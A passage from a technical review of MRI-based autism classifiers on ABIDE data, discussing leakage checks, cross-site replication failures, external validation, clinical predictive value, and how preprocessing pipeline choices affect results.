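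Setting aside a fifth of 1,035 people for the final test set leaves 828 for everything else, and the final accuracy has a standard error of 3.2 points. That is precise enough to detect a badly inflated score, but not to distinguish two pipelines whose accuracies differ by 2 points. The outer folds are better for that comparison.

A simple way to check for leakage is to shuffle the diagnoses and rerun the whole analysis. If accuracy doesn't fall to chance, information from the test data has probably leaked into training. Shuffling only within each site preserves that site's proportion of autistic people, so any accuracy above chance may come from recognising which site a scan came from.

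This check won't catch mistakes that lower accuracy. Mohammadpour and colleagues found that their code had correlated time points instead of brain regions, because it read the rows of each file as columns. Fixing this raised their average AUC from 0.571 to 0.798. If such an error affected the files from only one pipeline, researchers could easily mistake the drop in accuracy for a large effect of preprocessing.

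### 95 percent on 60 people

*Beyond Anatomy* presents two analyses of ABIDE with very different accuracies. The first used 400 people, with 280 for training, 60 for tuning and 60 for testing. A set of five graph attention networks, which treat the brain as a network of connected regions, reached 95.0 percent accuracy. The second used five-fold cross-validation on 1,035 people. A support vector machine reached 69.4 percent and another graph model, BrainGAT, reached 58.3 percent, against a baseline of about 51 percent.

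The 95.0 percent accuracy corresponds to 57 of 60 people, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 86 to 98 percent. Sampling error alone is therefore unlikely to explain the gap between the two analyses. But the interval is valid only if the researchers fixed the classifier before seeing the test results, and they acknowledge that feedback from the test set may have influenced which version of the networks they kept. The 60 people also came from sites that were in the training data, so the result does not show how well the classifier would work at a new hospital.

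A simpler graph network in the first analysis classified 44 of 60 people correctly, or 73.3 percent. Its interval of 61 to 83 percent is compatible with the support vector machine's result on the larger sample. The reported accuracy of a third network, 84.0 percent, is impossible with 60 people, since 50 correct answers give 83.3 percent and 51 give 85.0 percent. The paper notes this discrepancy but does not resolve it.

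The second analysis may also have inflated accuracy, because the team included diagnosis in ComBat and its records do not show whether it fitted ComBat only on the training participants. If information from the test participants leaked into training, the true accuracies are even lower than 69.4 and 58.3 percent, and the gap between the analyses is larger.

The first analysis's higher accuracy cannot be attributed to its manual FSL preprocessing, because the two analyses also differed in their participants, atlas, classifier, harmonisation and testing method. To isolate the effect of preprocessing, the team would have to process the same participants' scans both ways and keep everything else the same, including the folds. An easier first step would be to run the support vector machine on the 400-person sample with the same 60 test participants. Accuracy near 95 percent would suggest that the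 sample or its processing explains the higher result, while accuracy near 70 percent would suggest that the graph networks or the way the team selected them explains it.

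## Whether results hold in other studies and new samples

A classifier can pass a sound test within ABIDE and still fail on other data, and a difference found between autistic people and controls can fail to replicate in another team's study. The choice of pipeline is one possible reason. Others are that many studies are small, that sites differ in their scanners and participants, and that autism varies greatly from person to person.

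### Changing the pipeline or the site

A study by He and colleagues directly compared the effects of pipeline and site. They used scans from four ABIDE sites at New York University (NYU), San Diego State University, UCLA and the University of Michigan. Each site had 26 to 36 autistic people and about as many controls, all aged 10 to 20. They excluded anyone whose mean framewise displacement exceeded 0.2 mm and chose controls who had moved about as much as the autistic participants. They cleaned every scan in 31 ways, using different combinations of motion columns, tissue signals, global signal regression and censoring.

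For each site and pipeline, they calculated two maps of the 19,900 connections between 200 brain regions. One map showed a group's average connectivity, and the other showed the difference between autistic people and controls. The table gives the average rank correlation between maps.

| What changed | Average connectivity | Autism–control difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pipeline, at the same site | 0.92 | 0.80 |
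| Site, with the same pipeline | 0.86 | 0.09 |

The general layout of brain connectivity was therefore similar across pipelines and sites, but the autism–control difference was consistent only across pipelines. Among the pipeline choices, global signal regression affected that difference most. The difference maps correlated at 0.87 when both pipelines used it or neither did, and at 0.72 when only one did. It did not consistently improve agreement between sites, raising it for two pairs of sites and lowering it for the other four.

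Individual connections were no more consistent across sites. For each site, the researchers listed the connections that differed between the groups at p ≤ 0.005. They measured the overlap between sites with the Dice index, which is twice the number of shared connections divided by the total length of the two lists. The index averaged 0.01, equivalent to two lists of 100 connections with one in common. No connection differed at more than two of the four sites with any pipeline.

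This comparison is uneven, though, because the pipelines are tested on the same people. Two pipelines could agree well about a group difference that was entirely due to chance in that sample. Changing the site replaces everyone, so 0.09 reflects small samples as well as differences between sites.

A rough calculation shows how much small samples could matter. Suppose the true group differences are the same at every site and vary across connections with a standard deviation of σ, measured in units of the variation between people. With n people per group, sampling error adds a variance of 2/n, and the expected correlation between two sites' maps is

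r = σ² / (σ² + 2/n)

With n = 30, a correlation of 0.09 corresponds to a σ of about 0.08, so tiny but real differences that are the same at every site could produce this result. Raising the correlation to 0.5 would require about 300 people per group at each site. Larger differences that vary from site to site could also explain the low correlation, and the data are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

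Counting significant connections is an even stricter test. With 30 people per group, a true difference of half a standard deviation would pass the p ≤ 0.005 threshold at a given site only about 19 percent of the time, and at three or more of four sites about 2 percent of the time.

In the published version of the study, *Nonreplication of functional connectivity differences in autism spectrum disorder across multiple sites* (2020), He, Byrge and Kennedy surveyed the literature and found that their sample sizes, age range and preprocessing were typical of it. Many published lists of "altered connections" are therefore probably no more repeatable than the four lists in this study.

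Pooling data from several sites improves reproducibility but does not guarantee it. *Generalizability and reproducibility of functional connectivity in autism* compared several connectivity measures while controlling for age, sex, motion and site, and none gave fully reproducible findings. For example, positive correlations were significantly weaker in autistic people in ABIDE's first collection and in the two collections combined, but in the second collection alone, no difference remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

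### A difference that came from one site

An example from structural MRI shows how one site can create a finding in a large pooled sample. A 2017 study reported that autistic people have lower contrast between grey and white matter where the two meet, but a 2021 study reported higher contrast in some parts of the brain. The Transmitter's *Brain imaging do-over offers clues to field's replication problem* describes how Nicolas Traut, Roberto Toro and colleagues at the Institut Pasteur in Paris tried to resolve the disagreement.

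*No evidence for differences in contrast of the grey-white matter boundary* reports on ABIDE scans from 636 autistic people and 839 controls at 26 sites. In each scan, software found where brightness changed most sharply and calculated the ratio of the brightness on the two sides. The groups differed significantly, but the entire effect came from NYU and disappeared when the researchers left that site out. They also found no difference between 453 autistic and 311 non-autistic people from six centres in EU-AIMS, a European project that looks for biological markers of autism.

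One site can make the pooled group difference significant because even small differences can be significant in a large sample. Suppose a site with an eighth of the participants has an artificial group difference of one standard deviation and the other sites have none. The pooled difference is then 0.125 standard deviations, or 2.4 standard errors in a sample of this size. Adjusting for site does not remove this difference, because the adjustment corrects only for shifts shared by everyone at a site, including both groups. A better preprocessing pipeline might not help either if the fault lay in how the site collected the scans.

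Nobody knows what caused the group difference at NYU. Toro suggests that staff may have regularly scanned one group before the other while the scanner's signal slowly weakened. Because a uniform loss of brightness would cancel out in a ratio, the drift would have had to affect grey and white matter differently. Adriana Di Martino, who directs ABIDE, thinks the difference could be real and that smaller datasets may have missed it because autism is so varied. But EU-AIMS had groups of 453 and 311 people, which gives a single test at the 5 percent level an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations. Correcting for many brain regions would lower that chance.

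Mallar Chakravarty, who led the 2021 study, points out that his team used stricter quality control and may have used a different subset of ABIDE. The two teams also measured contrast differently. These differences are good reasons not to treat the new study as an exact repeat, but they do not explain why the effect appeared at only one of 26 sites.

Researchers can check for this problem by repeating a group comparison with each site left out in turn. Leaving out NYU is especially important because it contributes more scans to ABIDE than any other site.

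### A challenge with a hidden test set

In 2018, an international competition tested whether classifiers could predict autism in people whose scans the competitors had never seen. Traut, Heuer and colleagues report in *Insights from an autism imaging biomarker challenge* that 146 people took part and 61 teams made 589 submissions. The organisers combined both ABIDE collections with scans from the Robert Debré Hospital in Paris. They released data from 1,150 people, 549 of them autistic, and kept back data from another 967, 398 of them autistic. Competitors submitted code, which the organisers' server trained on the public data and scored on the hidden data.

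Every team received the same processed measurements, including regional volumes, thicknesses and surface areas from FreeSurfer 6.0, and resting-state signals from one functional pipeline, extracted using several atlases. The organisers kept poor-quality scans and supplied quality ratings from three experts.

A combination of the ten best entries reached an AUC of 0.80 on the hidden data. Functional scans alone gave 0.79 and structural measurements alone gave 0.66. The combined classifier's AUC fell to 0.72 on EU-AIMS, which the organisers added after the competition. If they used about as many EU-AIMS scans as the boundary study did, the fall is more than three standard errors and is unlikely to be due to chance.

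Performance does not always fall this much on a different scanner. The Paris hospital's scanner had half the magnetic field strength of the others, yet the top ten entries had a median AUC of 0.81 there, compared with 0.77 on the hidden ABIDE scans. However, the hospital's data may not have been entirely new to the classifiers, because 56 of its participants were also in ABIDE. The organisers missed this overlap during the competition and removed the duplicates from later analyses. They suspect that the EU-AIMS result was lower because its participants differed in IQ, but they did not test this.

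Because all the teams started from the same measurements, differences in preprocessing cannot explain why some entries beat others. The entries differed in their choice of atlas, connectivity measure and learning method, and the atlas mattered most. The organisers' example program had an AUC of 0.716 with an atlas of 39 regions and 0.790 with an atlas of 249 regions. The best of the hundreds of submissions reached 0.799, an improvement of less than 0.01 over the example program with the larger atlas.

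The design cannot show how much preprocessing matters, because all entries used the same processed version of each measurement. An error in that processing would have affected every entry without showing up in the ranking. To rank preprocessing pipelines in the same way, organisers would have to release several processed versions of the public scans and hide the matching versions of the test scans.

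The hidden data also showed that entries had overfitted the public data. Competitors could see their cross-validated scores on the public data, and those scores rose during the competition without a comparable rise on the hidden data. Entries with AUCs well above 0.8 on the public data scored lower on the hidden data. Deep-learning entries overfitted most, and simpler methods, such as logistic regression, overfitted less. Entries ranked in roughly the same order on EU-AIMS as on the hidden data, so a hidden test set can show which classifiers are better even if it overstates how well they will work elsewhere.

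Traut and colleagues' results show that MRI scans contain information about autism diagnosis. They also conclude that MRI is a "powerful and reliable method" for studying autism, but "reliable" is harder to accept because their classifier's AUC fell by 0.08 on the first fully separate sample, and they themselves call the classifier fragile.

### Accuracy since 2013

Autism classifiers were less accurate when researchers combined data from several sites. Earlier work at single sites had reached about 80 percent accuracy. In 2013, *Multisite functional connectivity MRI classification of autism* applied much the same method to 964 people from 16 ABIDE sites, with 26.4 million connections per person. The best of five settings gave 60.0 percent accuracy, and using all the connections gave 55.7 percent. Labelling everyone a control would have given 53.6 percent. Accuracy was higher at sites with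 longer scans, which is consistent with correlations being noisier in short scans.

Methods have improved since then, but the newer ones differ less than their published scores suggest. When researchers trained five widely used kinds of model on ABIDE and tested them the same way, each reached about 70 percent accuracy. The models ranged from a support vector machine to graph networks that also use age and sex. The best result, 72.2 percent, came from combining several graph networks and adding structural measurements.

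Published accuracies vary much more. *Multi-Site Classification of Autism Spectrum Disorder Using Spatially Constrained ICA* lists 23 earlier results between 58.7 and 83.0 percent. Three of them, each based on 1,035 people and the CC200 atlas, were 58.7, 61.0 and 70.9 percent. Since the type of model made little difference under equal conditions, much of this spread probably comes from who was included, what data the model received and how researchers tested it.

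Some studies still report very high scores. *Group-wise sparse coding for the discovery of functional connectivity-based biomarkers*, from 2026, reports 93 to 99 percent in cross-validation within its own sample of children and adolescents. The study selected features inside each fold, which avoids an obvious source of data leakage, and it describes testing on an independent sample as an essential next step. Without that test, the result is weak evidence of how well the method would work for other children.

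In *Automated diagnosis of autism*, Valizadeh, Moassefi and colleagues reviewed 344 studies that used brain scans, electrical recordings and other data. They assessed the studies with an adapted version of QUADAS-2, a checklist for bias in studies of diagnostic tests, which covers how researchers chose participants, ran the test and established the true diagnosis. They concluded that the literature is "rife with bias". Their pooled AUCs, which range from 0.71 to 0.90 depending on the type of data, therefore come largely from studies they consider biased.

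The studies also share many participants. They report 186,020 in total, but Valizadeh and colleagues estimate that only 51,129 are different people, so the average person appears 3.6 times. Many papers that agree may be reusing the same scans.

### Recent tests on outside samples

A few teams have trained a classifier on one collection of scans and tested it on another. Itahashi, Yamashita and colleagues (2024) ran the most thorough test, in *Generalizable and transportable resting-state neural signatures characterized by functional networks*. They processed all scans with fMRIPrep and trained a form of logistic regression that keeps only the most useful connections. They trained it on 180 autistic adults and 550 controls in Japan, and its AUC in cross-validation was 0.84. They tested the classifier on five other samples, including one from the Healthy Brain Network, a US project that mainly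 scans children and adolescents.

Mohammadpour and colleagues trained a classifier on ABIDE's first collection and applied it unchanged to 847 people from the second. *M2LG-DG* (2026) trained on 19 ABIDE samples at a time and tested on the one left out, either NYU or Utah. Its developers chose these two sites by size alone, before training any model on ABIDE.

| Study | Test sample | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- |
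| Traut and colleagues | EU-AIMS | 0.72 |
| Itahashi and colleagues | Other Japanese adults | 0.78 |
| Itahashi and colleagues | ABIDE adults | 0.70 |
| Itahashi and colleagues | Adolescents | 0.71 |
| Itahashi and colleagues | Healthy Brain Network | 0.70 |
| Itahashi and colleagues | Children under 12 | 0.66 |
| Mohammadpour and colleagues | ABIDE's second collection | 0.74 |
| *M2LG-DG* | NYU and Utah, average | 0.72 |

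All these results are better than chance, but none is close to the scores above 90 percent that some papers report from internal tests. Three of the teams each used a different functional pipeline and scored in a similar range. This is only weak evidence that no one pipeline would have performed far better than the others, because the studies also differed in many other ways.

Some of these results may overstate how well the classifiers perform. Itahashi and colleagues harmonised each test sample with ComBat and included diagnosis in the model, which can leak the true labels. Without harmonisation, the AUC was 0.64 instead of 0.70 for ABIDE adults, and 0.75 instead of 0.78 for Japanese adults. They interpret this difference as evidence that harmonisation is necessary, but the leak may explain part of it. *M2LG-DG* also used each person's IQ scores, so its AUC does not measure what the scans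 alone contribute. ABIDE's two collections share ten institutions, so testing on the second is less demanding than testing on data from new hospitals.

Outside samples need to be large to give precise estimates of accuracy. An older paper, *A small number of abnormal brain connections predicts adult autism spectrum disorder*, applied a Japanese classifier, without retuning, to 88 American adults from ABIDE and classified 75 percent of them correctly. With only 88 people, the 95 percent interval runs from about 66 to 84 percent. The later Japanese classifier had an accuracy of 62 percent on ABIDE adults.

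Graph networks can do much worse at new sites. *Learning beyond Site Bias for OOD Generalization in Brain Networks* (2026) tested models by leaving out one ABIDE site at a time. A standard graph convolutional network classified 58.6 percent of people correctly with one version of the data and 50.4 percent with the CC200 atlas, while a graph attention network's accuracy rose from 54.8 to 56.7 percent. These were comparison models for a new method, so their settings may not have been the best possible.

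### Age and the variety of autism

In the Japanese study, Itahashi and colleagues also tested whether group differences in connectivity carry over between samples. They calculated the autism–control difference for each of 71,631 connections and correlated the results from their training sample with those from the other samples. The correlation was 0.35 for other Japanese adults, 0.16 for ABIDE adults, 0.20 for adolescents and 0.02 for children. The first three are higher than the average of 0.09 between the four ABIDE sites, as one would expect with a training sample of 730 people. The near-zero correlation for children suggests that the differences also depend on age, although the children's scans may just have been noisier.

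The classifier still had an AUC of 0.66 in children because it uses only a small share of the connections. Of the 141 connections it relied on most consistently, 41 differed in the same direction in all six samples.

The brain differences between autistic people and controls may also vary from one autistic person to another. In 2026, the Italian Institute of Technology's *Brain Scans Reveal Two Distinct Subtypes of Autism With Different Underlying Biology* announced a study that found two patterns of connectivity, one unusually weak and one unusually strong. About 25 percent of the autistic people examined had one of the two patterns. In a group average, the patterns would partly cancel out. A program that detected both patterns perfectly but nothing else, and never flagged a control, would have a sensitivity of only 25 percent. Its accuracy would be 62.5 percent with equal numbers of autistic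 people and controls. Better preprocessing could not raise either figure, because the other autistic people would not have these patterns.

Clarke, Urchs and colleagues (2025) accept this limit in *High-precision machine learning identifies a reproducible functional connectivity signature of autism* and look only for people with a very distinctive pattern. They developed their method on 452 males from ABIDE's first collection and tested it on 424 males from the second, half of them autistic. The method flagged ten people, nine of whom had an autism diagnosis, giving a sensitivity of 4.2 percent and a specificity of 99.5 percent. The researchers excluded women and girls because there were too few of them, so the result does not apply to them.

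What people do in the scanner can matter as much as preprocessing. *Temporally-resolved deep learning reveals autism symptom-specific neural signatures during naturalistic social experiences* compared scans of the same people at rest and while watching film clips, using identical preprocessing. Accuracy was 63 percent at rest and 73 percent with the better clip. That 10-point difference is larger than the usual difference between the C-PAC, CCS and DPARSF pipelines. However, it comes from cross-validation in one group of participants and needs to be tested on new people.

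### What a positive result would mean

The positive predictive value, or share of positive results that are correct, is easy to calculate for different groups of people with odds:

odds after a positive result = odds before × sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

If 3 percent of people are autistic, the odds that a person is autistic are 3 to 97 before testing. If the test's sensitivity and specificity are both 70 percent, a positive result multiplies those odds by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33, which gives 7 to 97. About 7 in 100 positive results are then correct.

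Estimates of autism prevalence vary. Valizadeh and colleagues cite 1 in 100 children worldwide, less than half the US figure of 1 in 44, and Clarke and colleagues use 1 in 90. The table shows the share of positive results that would be correct at three prevalence rates. The highest, 30 percent, represents a hypothetical clinic that sees only people with suspected autism. The second row uses a strict cutoff at which the challenge's combined classifier flagged 3 percent of the controls in the hidden data.

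| Test | Autistic people it detects | 1% autistic | 3% autistic | 30% autistic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity and specificity of 70% | 70% | 2% | 7% | 50% |
| Challenge classifier, strict cutoff | 25% | 8% | 21% | 78% |
| Signature from Clarke and colleagues | 4% | 8% | 22% | 79% |

The stricter tests make positive results more trustworthy, but they miss most autistic people. Among 10,000 people, 300 of them autistic, the challenge classifier would find 76 of the autistic people and wrongly flag 291 others. The signature would find about 13 and wrongly flag 46. With a looser cutoff, the challenge classifier detects about 88 percent of autistic people but also flags half of the controls.

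The figures for the stricter tests are uncertain. The signature's specificity is based on one false positive among 212 controls, and a second would roughly halve the share of positive results that are correct at low prevalence. The challenge classifier's figures come from the hidden data, where its AUC was 0.80, and it would probably do worse on people like those in EU-AIMS.

The last column is also too optimistic, because it is calculated as if the non-autistic people at the clinic resembled the controls in research. Most would have been referred because of some difficulty, and many would have another condition. The autism classifier from Itahashi and colleagues labelled 58 percent of people with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) as autistic, along with 56 percent of people with schizophrenia and 33 percent of people with major depression. The autism classifier from Mohammadpour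 and colleagues partly separated people with ADHD from controls, with an AUC of 0.63. Both classifiers seem to detect something not specific to autism.

The classifier flagged 58 percent of people with ADHD as autistic, which could make a positive result nearly useless in a clinic. On the new sample of Japanese adults, the classifier had a sensitivity of 63 percent and a specificity of 78 percent. If 30 percent of a clinic's patients were autistic and the rest resembled the controls in that sample, 55 percent of positive results would be correct. If the rest all had ADHD and were flagged at the 58 percent rate, only 32 percent would be correct, barely more than the 30 percent expected without a scan. The 58 percent figure is uncertain by about 12 points either way because the ADHD group had only 62 people.

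Most studies compare autistic people only with typically developing controls, so they cannot show whether the results would hold in a clinic. The review by Valizadeh and colleagues included only studies that made this comparison. In the challenge data, 97 percent of the ABIDE participants had an IQ above 80, so the data provide almost no evidence about autistic people with an intellectual disability. Researchers would need to test the classifiers on people who were referred for assessment and scanned before diagnosis, including those later found to have ADHD, a language disorder or no condition at all.

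## Choosing, fixing and reporting a standard pipeline

To test a classifier on newly referred patients, a team needs a pipeline it can run on their scans. ABIDE's shared files cannot serve this purpose because they come from old software and cover only the first collection. The most popular choice today is fMRIPrep. C-PAC, CCS and DPARSF (now part of the DPABI toolbox) are still in use, according to Fales and colleagues.

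### What the tools settle and what they leave open

fMRIPrep, whose version 1.0 came out in 2018, combines programs from FSL, AFNI and other packages into one workflow. It corrects for head movement, aligns the functional images with the structural scan and warps them to a template. It also calculates the usual noise columns, such as motion estimates and average tissue signals, but does not subtract them. The user still decides which columns to regress out, whether to filter, censor images or remove the global signal, and which atlas to use. "We used fMRIPrep" therefore describes only the first half of a pipeline.

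A 2025 study, *Predicting Parkinson's disease trajectory using clinical and functional MRI features*, shows how much work remains after running fMRIPrep. The researchers passed fMRIPrep's output to ICA-AROMA to identify noise components, then used another program to regress out those components along with six motion estimates and two tissue averages. They also had to replace fMRIPrep's default template with one that ICA-AROMA could use.

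C-PAC can run the whole sequence, including noise removal and connectivity analysis, and the user controls each step through a settings file. *Why experimental variation in neuroimaging should be embraced* (Kiar, Mumford and colleagues, 2024) explains that C-PAC also includes copies of other pipelines, such as fMRIPrep, to make comparisons easier. With so many options, readers learn little about the processing from the name "C-PAC" unless the team publishes its settings file.

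The Brain Imaging Data Structure (BIDS) is a standard for naming and organising scan files and for recording details such as the time between images and the order of the slices. Software can read these details directly, so the user doesn't have to type them in, which makes the slice-order mistake described earlier less likely. But a BIDS file can still contain the wrong slice order, and a program that checks only the format won't detect the error.

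Containers fix the program version and system libraries, but not the hardware or the way a computer divides work between processors. *Open-source platforms to investigate analytical flexibility in neuroimaging* (2025) lists both as further sources of variation.

| Tool | What it fixes | What the user must still choose or check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BIDS | File names, folders and the format of scan details | Whether the details are correct |
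| Container | Program version and system libraries | Hardware, parallel processing, random starting values |
| fMRIPrep | The main correction and alignment steps | Template, output resolution, noise removal, filtering, censoring, atlas |
| C-PAC | The full sequence, once the settings file is final | Almost every setting in that file |

A team that plans to use a classifier for years should consider fMRIPrep's long-term support version, which changes less than the main one. For very young children, the team may need *fMRIPrep Lifespan* (2025), whose first version is designed for early development after birth. It would also need new training data, because ABIDE's youngest participants were five.

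ABIDE's own list of preprocessed data does not include an fMRIPrep version of either collection, so teams that want one have to process the raw scans themselves. Itahashi and colleagues did this for the ABIDE adults they used to test their Japanese classifier. To show whether fMRIPrep changes the accuracy, a team would have to train the same classifier on fMRIPrep data and on the shared C-PAC data from the same people. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

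### Five pipelines on the same scans

The most detailed comparison of current pipelines used healthy people. *Moving beyond processing- and analysis-related variation in resting-state functional brain imaging* (Li, Bianchini Esper and colleagues, 2024) compared CCS, C-PAC, DPARSF, fMRIPrep and ABCD-BIDS, a pipeline for a large US study of adolescents. The scans came from 29 young adults in Hangzhou, each with ten 10-minute sessions. The comparison covered only minimal preprocessing, the correction and alignment steps before noise removal, so disputed steps such as global signal regression cannot explain the differences between the pipelines' results.

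For each pair of pipelines, the researchers correlated the two versions of each person's network. They also calculated the intraclass correlation (ICC) for each connection, which is roughly

ICC = variance between people / (variance between people + variance between pipelines)

At an ICC of 0.8, people differ from one another with four times the variance that the pipelines add. The researchers aimed for at least 0.9. With an atlas of 200 regions, the results were:

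| Pipelines | Correlation between networks | ICC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CCS, C-PAC and fMRIPrep with one another | 0.81–0.86 | 0.74–0.82 |
| ABCD-BIDS with the others | 0.67–0.76 | 0.56–0.65 |
| DPARSF with the others | 0.64–0.73 | 0.50–0.61 |

Agreement was even lower with atlases of 600 and 1,000 regions. When the researchers ranked the 29 people by summary measures of their networks, switching pipelines moved people by an average of 8.5 places. Reversing the order would move them by an average of 14.5 places, and shuffling it randomly would move them by about 9.7. By these measures, the rankings from different pipelines hardly matched.

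*Common Data Elements, Scalable Data Management Infrastructure, and Analytics Workflows* describes a separate comparison of four pipelines, in which connectivity estimates from pairs of pipelines correlated at 0.5 to 0.9. fMRIPrep gave consistently stronger connections than the other three. If a classifier trained on another pipeline's output were applied to fMRIPrep data, such a difference could affect its output as if it were a feature of the patient.

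To find out why the pipelines disagreed, Li and colleagues used C-PAC to change one step at a time, which gave 48 configurations. Warping the structural scan to the template caused the most disagreement among CCS, C-PAC and fMRIPrep. ABCD-BIDS differed mainly because it did not use the boundary between grey and white matter to align functional and structural scans. With this option switched on, ABCD-BIDS agreed with the other three pipelines about as well as those three agreed with one another. Different ways of separating brain from background had no significant effect overall.

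Matching a single step did not eliminate the differences between two pipelines, and sometimes increased them. For example, fMRIPrep agreed less with CCS after the researchers replaced its warping program with CCS's. Agreement also depended on two settings that papers rarely report, the template version and the output resolution. fMRIPrep defaults to a 2009 template and the scan's original resolution. Within fMRIPrep, outputs from these defaults and from an older template had a median ICC of 0.89 at best.

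When the researchers then matched all the main steps, C-PAC's copies of ABCD-BIDS, CCS and fMRIPrep agreed with the originals at a median ICC above 0.98. The researchers did not try to copy DPARSF, which depends on the commercial program MATLAB. The Child Mind Institute, which led the study according to Medical Xpress' *Study reveals next frontier in reproducible brain imaging for neuroscience discovery* (2024), also develops C-PAC and so has an interest in this result, but others can check it because the code and connectivity data are public. Careful matching can therefore remove most of the disagreement between pipelines, though two matched pipelines can still share the same error.

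Even perfect matching would not make one short scan reliable. The table gives the median ICC for different sessions with the same people.

| Scan time per person | Same pipeline | Different pipelines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 minutes | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| 50 minutes | 0.61 | 0.43 |

Changing the pipeline reduced the ICC by about a third in both rows, but scan length mattered more. ABIDE's scans last about six minutes on average, so the same person's measurements would probably vary greatly between sessions whichever pipeline a team chose.

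Li and colleagues used four pipelines to predict sex, not autism, from the scans of 104 children and adolescents. Accuracy was similar across pipelines, but the brain regions that mattered most to the classifier varied substantially. The less two pipelines agreed on connectivity, the less they agreed on the important regions. In a 2022 version of the paper, sex predictions were inconsistent across pipelines for 18 of 29 adults (62.1 percent) and for 34.5 percent of a second sample of 29. A person's predictions probably counted as inconsistent if even one pipeline differed from the rest, so the rate for any two pipelines would be lower. The researchers caution that the samples were small, but the ABIDE studies lack counts of this kind.

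### 768 ways to build a network

After preprocessing and noise removal, researchers still have to turn the signals into a network. Luppi, Gellersen and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic evaluation of fMRI data-processing pipelines for consistent functional connectomics*, compared 768 ways of doing this. They combined four types of atlas in three sizes, two connectivity measures, eight rules for discarding connections, and networks with or without connection strengths, and ran every combination with and without global signal regression:

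4 × 3 × 2 × 8 × 2 × 2 = 768

They used portrait divergence to measure the difference between two networks by comparing their structure at every scale. It ranges from 0, when one network can stand in for the other without loss of information, to 1, when all the information is lost. A method had to meet each of five criteria in every dataset to which that criterion applied.

| Criterion | Methods that passed |
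| --- | --- |
| Among the best 20 percent at giving similar networks for two scans of the same person | 154 |
| Detects a larger change under general anaesthesia than between two waking scans | 85 |
| Makes most people's networks more like their own second scan than like other people's | 609 |
| Differences between scans do not follow differences in head motion | 566 |
| Never discards every connection in a network | 700 |

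Only nine methods passed all five criteria. That number alone does not show that the nine are special, because multiplying the pass rates would also predict about nine if passing one criterion were unrelated to passing another. Better evidence is that the methods performed consistently across datasets, where their rankings for similarity between repeated scans correlated at 0.73 to 0.97. All nine used Pearson correlation and kept the connection strengths. Five also used the same rule for discarding connections, which keeps every region linked to the network while balancing efficiency against the number and cost of the links.

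Seven of the nine used global signal regression, but this is weak evidence that it helps. If it made no difference, at least seven of nine would include it by chance about 9 percent of the time. Across all 768 methods, Luppi and colleagues found no significant difference in overall performance between those that used it and those that didn't.

The study did not test autism diagnosis either, though Luppi and colleagues expect their recommendations to apply to datasets like ABIDE. Many autism classifiers use the complete set of correlations, which the study did not evaluate because all eight of its rules discard some connections. The effect of anaesthesia on the brain is also far larger than any known average difference between autistic people and controls. A method that detects anaesthesia may therefore still miss autism, although one that cannot detect anaesthesia is a poor choice.

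### One standard or several pipelines

Supporters of a single standard want studies to be comparable. *Analysis of task-based functional MRI data preprocessed with fMRIPrep* describes custom processing for each study as "time consuming, error prone and unsuitable for combining datasets from many sources". If two hospitals use the same pipeline and get different results, they can rule out the software and look for the cause in their patients or scanners. A standard also gives teams less freedom to adjust the processing until the accuracy looks good.

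The main objection to a standard pipeline is that everyone who uses it can share its errors. Luppi and colleagues found 38 methods that, in two datasets, wrongly showed a significantly larger change between two waking scans than between waking and anaesthesia. A review that pooled studies using one of these methods would repeat the error. It is also unclear which pipeline should be the standard. *Eliminating accidental deviations to minimize generalization error and maximize replicability* evaluated 192 C-PAC pipelines on 28 collections of repeated scans, and according to Kiar and colleagues, none was consistently best.

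Supporters can reply that a standard doesn't have to be the best pipeline for every dataset. Many people check a widely used program for errors, and one correction reaches all its users, while a mistake in a laboratory's private script may never be found. This holds only if someone maintains the software. NIAK's duplicate files, for example, have stayed in ABIDE's shared release.

Kiar and colleagues argue for using several pipelines because any result depends partly on the methods that produced it. They cite a project in which 70 teams analysed the same brain scans and disagreed considerably about which hypotheses the data supported, even though their brain maps were often very similar. Li and colleagues recommend repeating an analysis with a second pipeline, chosen before the project starts. If the result changes, it may still be right, but readers learn that it depends on the processing.

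Using several pipelines multiplies the computing, the storage and the number of results to explain. It can also make the combined result worse. According to Kiar and colleagues, this can happen when the pipelines are so similar that they add variation without making the result more general, or when one is so poor that it mainly adds noise. They respond that researchers need only a few reasonable alternatives, chosen for the steps most likely to matter. For example, they suggest two or three operating systems.

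Fixing one pipeline for an autism classifier is compatible with testing it on several. A clinic needs one fixed pipeline, the same one that processed the training data. Before anyone adopts the classifier, researchers should test it with other pipelines to see whether its accuracy and the labels it assigns depend on the choice of pipeline.

### Testing a claim across pipelines

Researchers who run several pipelines need a rule for drawing one conclusion from the results. Ozenne, Nørgaard and colleagues (2025) propose one in *A sensitivity analysis of preprocessing pipelines* and illustrate it with 384 ways of processing positron emission tomography (PET) scans. They run the same analysis on each pipeline's output to get an estimated effect and its standard error, then calculate how much each participant raises or lowers each estimate. If participants influence two estimates similarly, the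 two pipelines provide largely the same evidence.

The method can test two different hypotheses:

- *No pipeline shows an effect.* The test takes the largest t-statistic, ignoring its sign, and compares it with a threshold that allows for the number of pipelines and the correlations between them. With four uncorrelated pipelines and a large sample, the threshold is about 2.5, compared with the usual 1.96 for one.
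- *At least one pipeline shows no effect.* Researchers can reject this only if every pipeline gives a significant result on its own.

Ozenne and colleagues designed the method for estimated effects, but the same reasoning applies to accuracy on a separate test set, since accuracy is an average of ones and zeros. Suppose a team tests four pipelines on 207 people, a fifth of the common ABIDE sample, and gets accuracies of 70, 68, 66 and 57 percent. Labelling everyone a control would give 51 percent. The best pipeline beats this baseline by about 5.9 standard errors, so the team can reject the first hypothesis. The worst beats it by about 1.7, so the team can't reject the second. The team could report that the scans contain information about diagnosis, but not that the classifier works with all four pipelines.

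Each added pipeline makes the second test harder to pass, and one poor pipeline can block a positive result, so the team should choose the set of pipelines before seeing any results. Ozenne and colleagues also estimate the share of pipelines with evidence for an effect, but a low share may only mean that the study was too small. In their simulations of a real effect, the share was typically 10 percent or less with 10 people per group, and 65 to 99 percent with 500.

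To estimate a single combined effect, the method gives each pipeline a weight:

w = V⁻¹1 / (1ᵀV⁻¹1)

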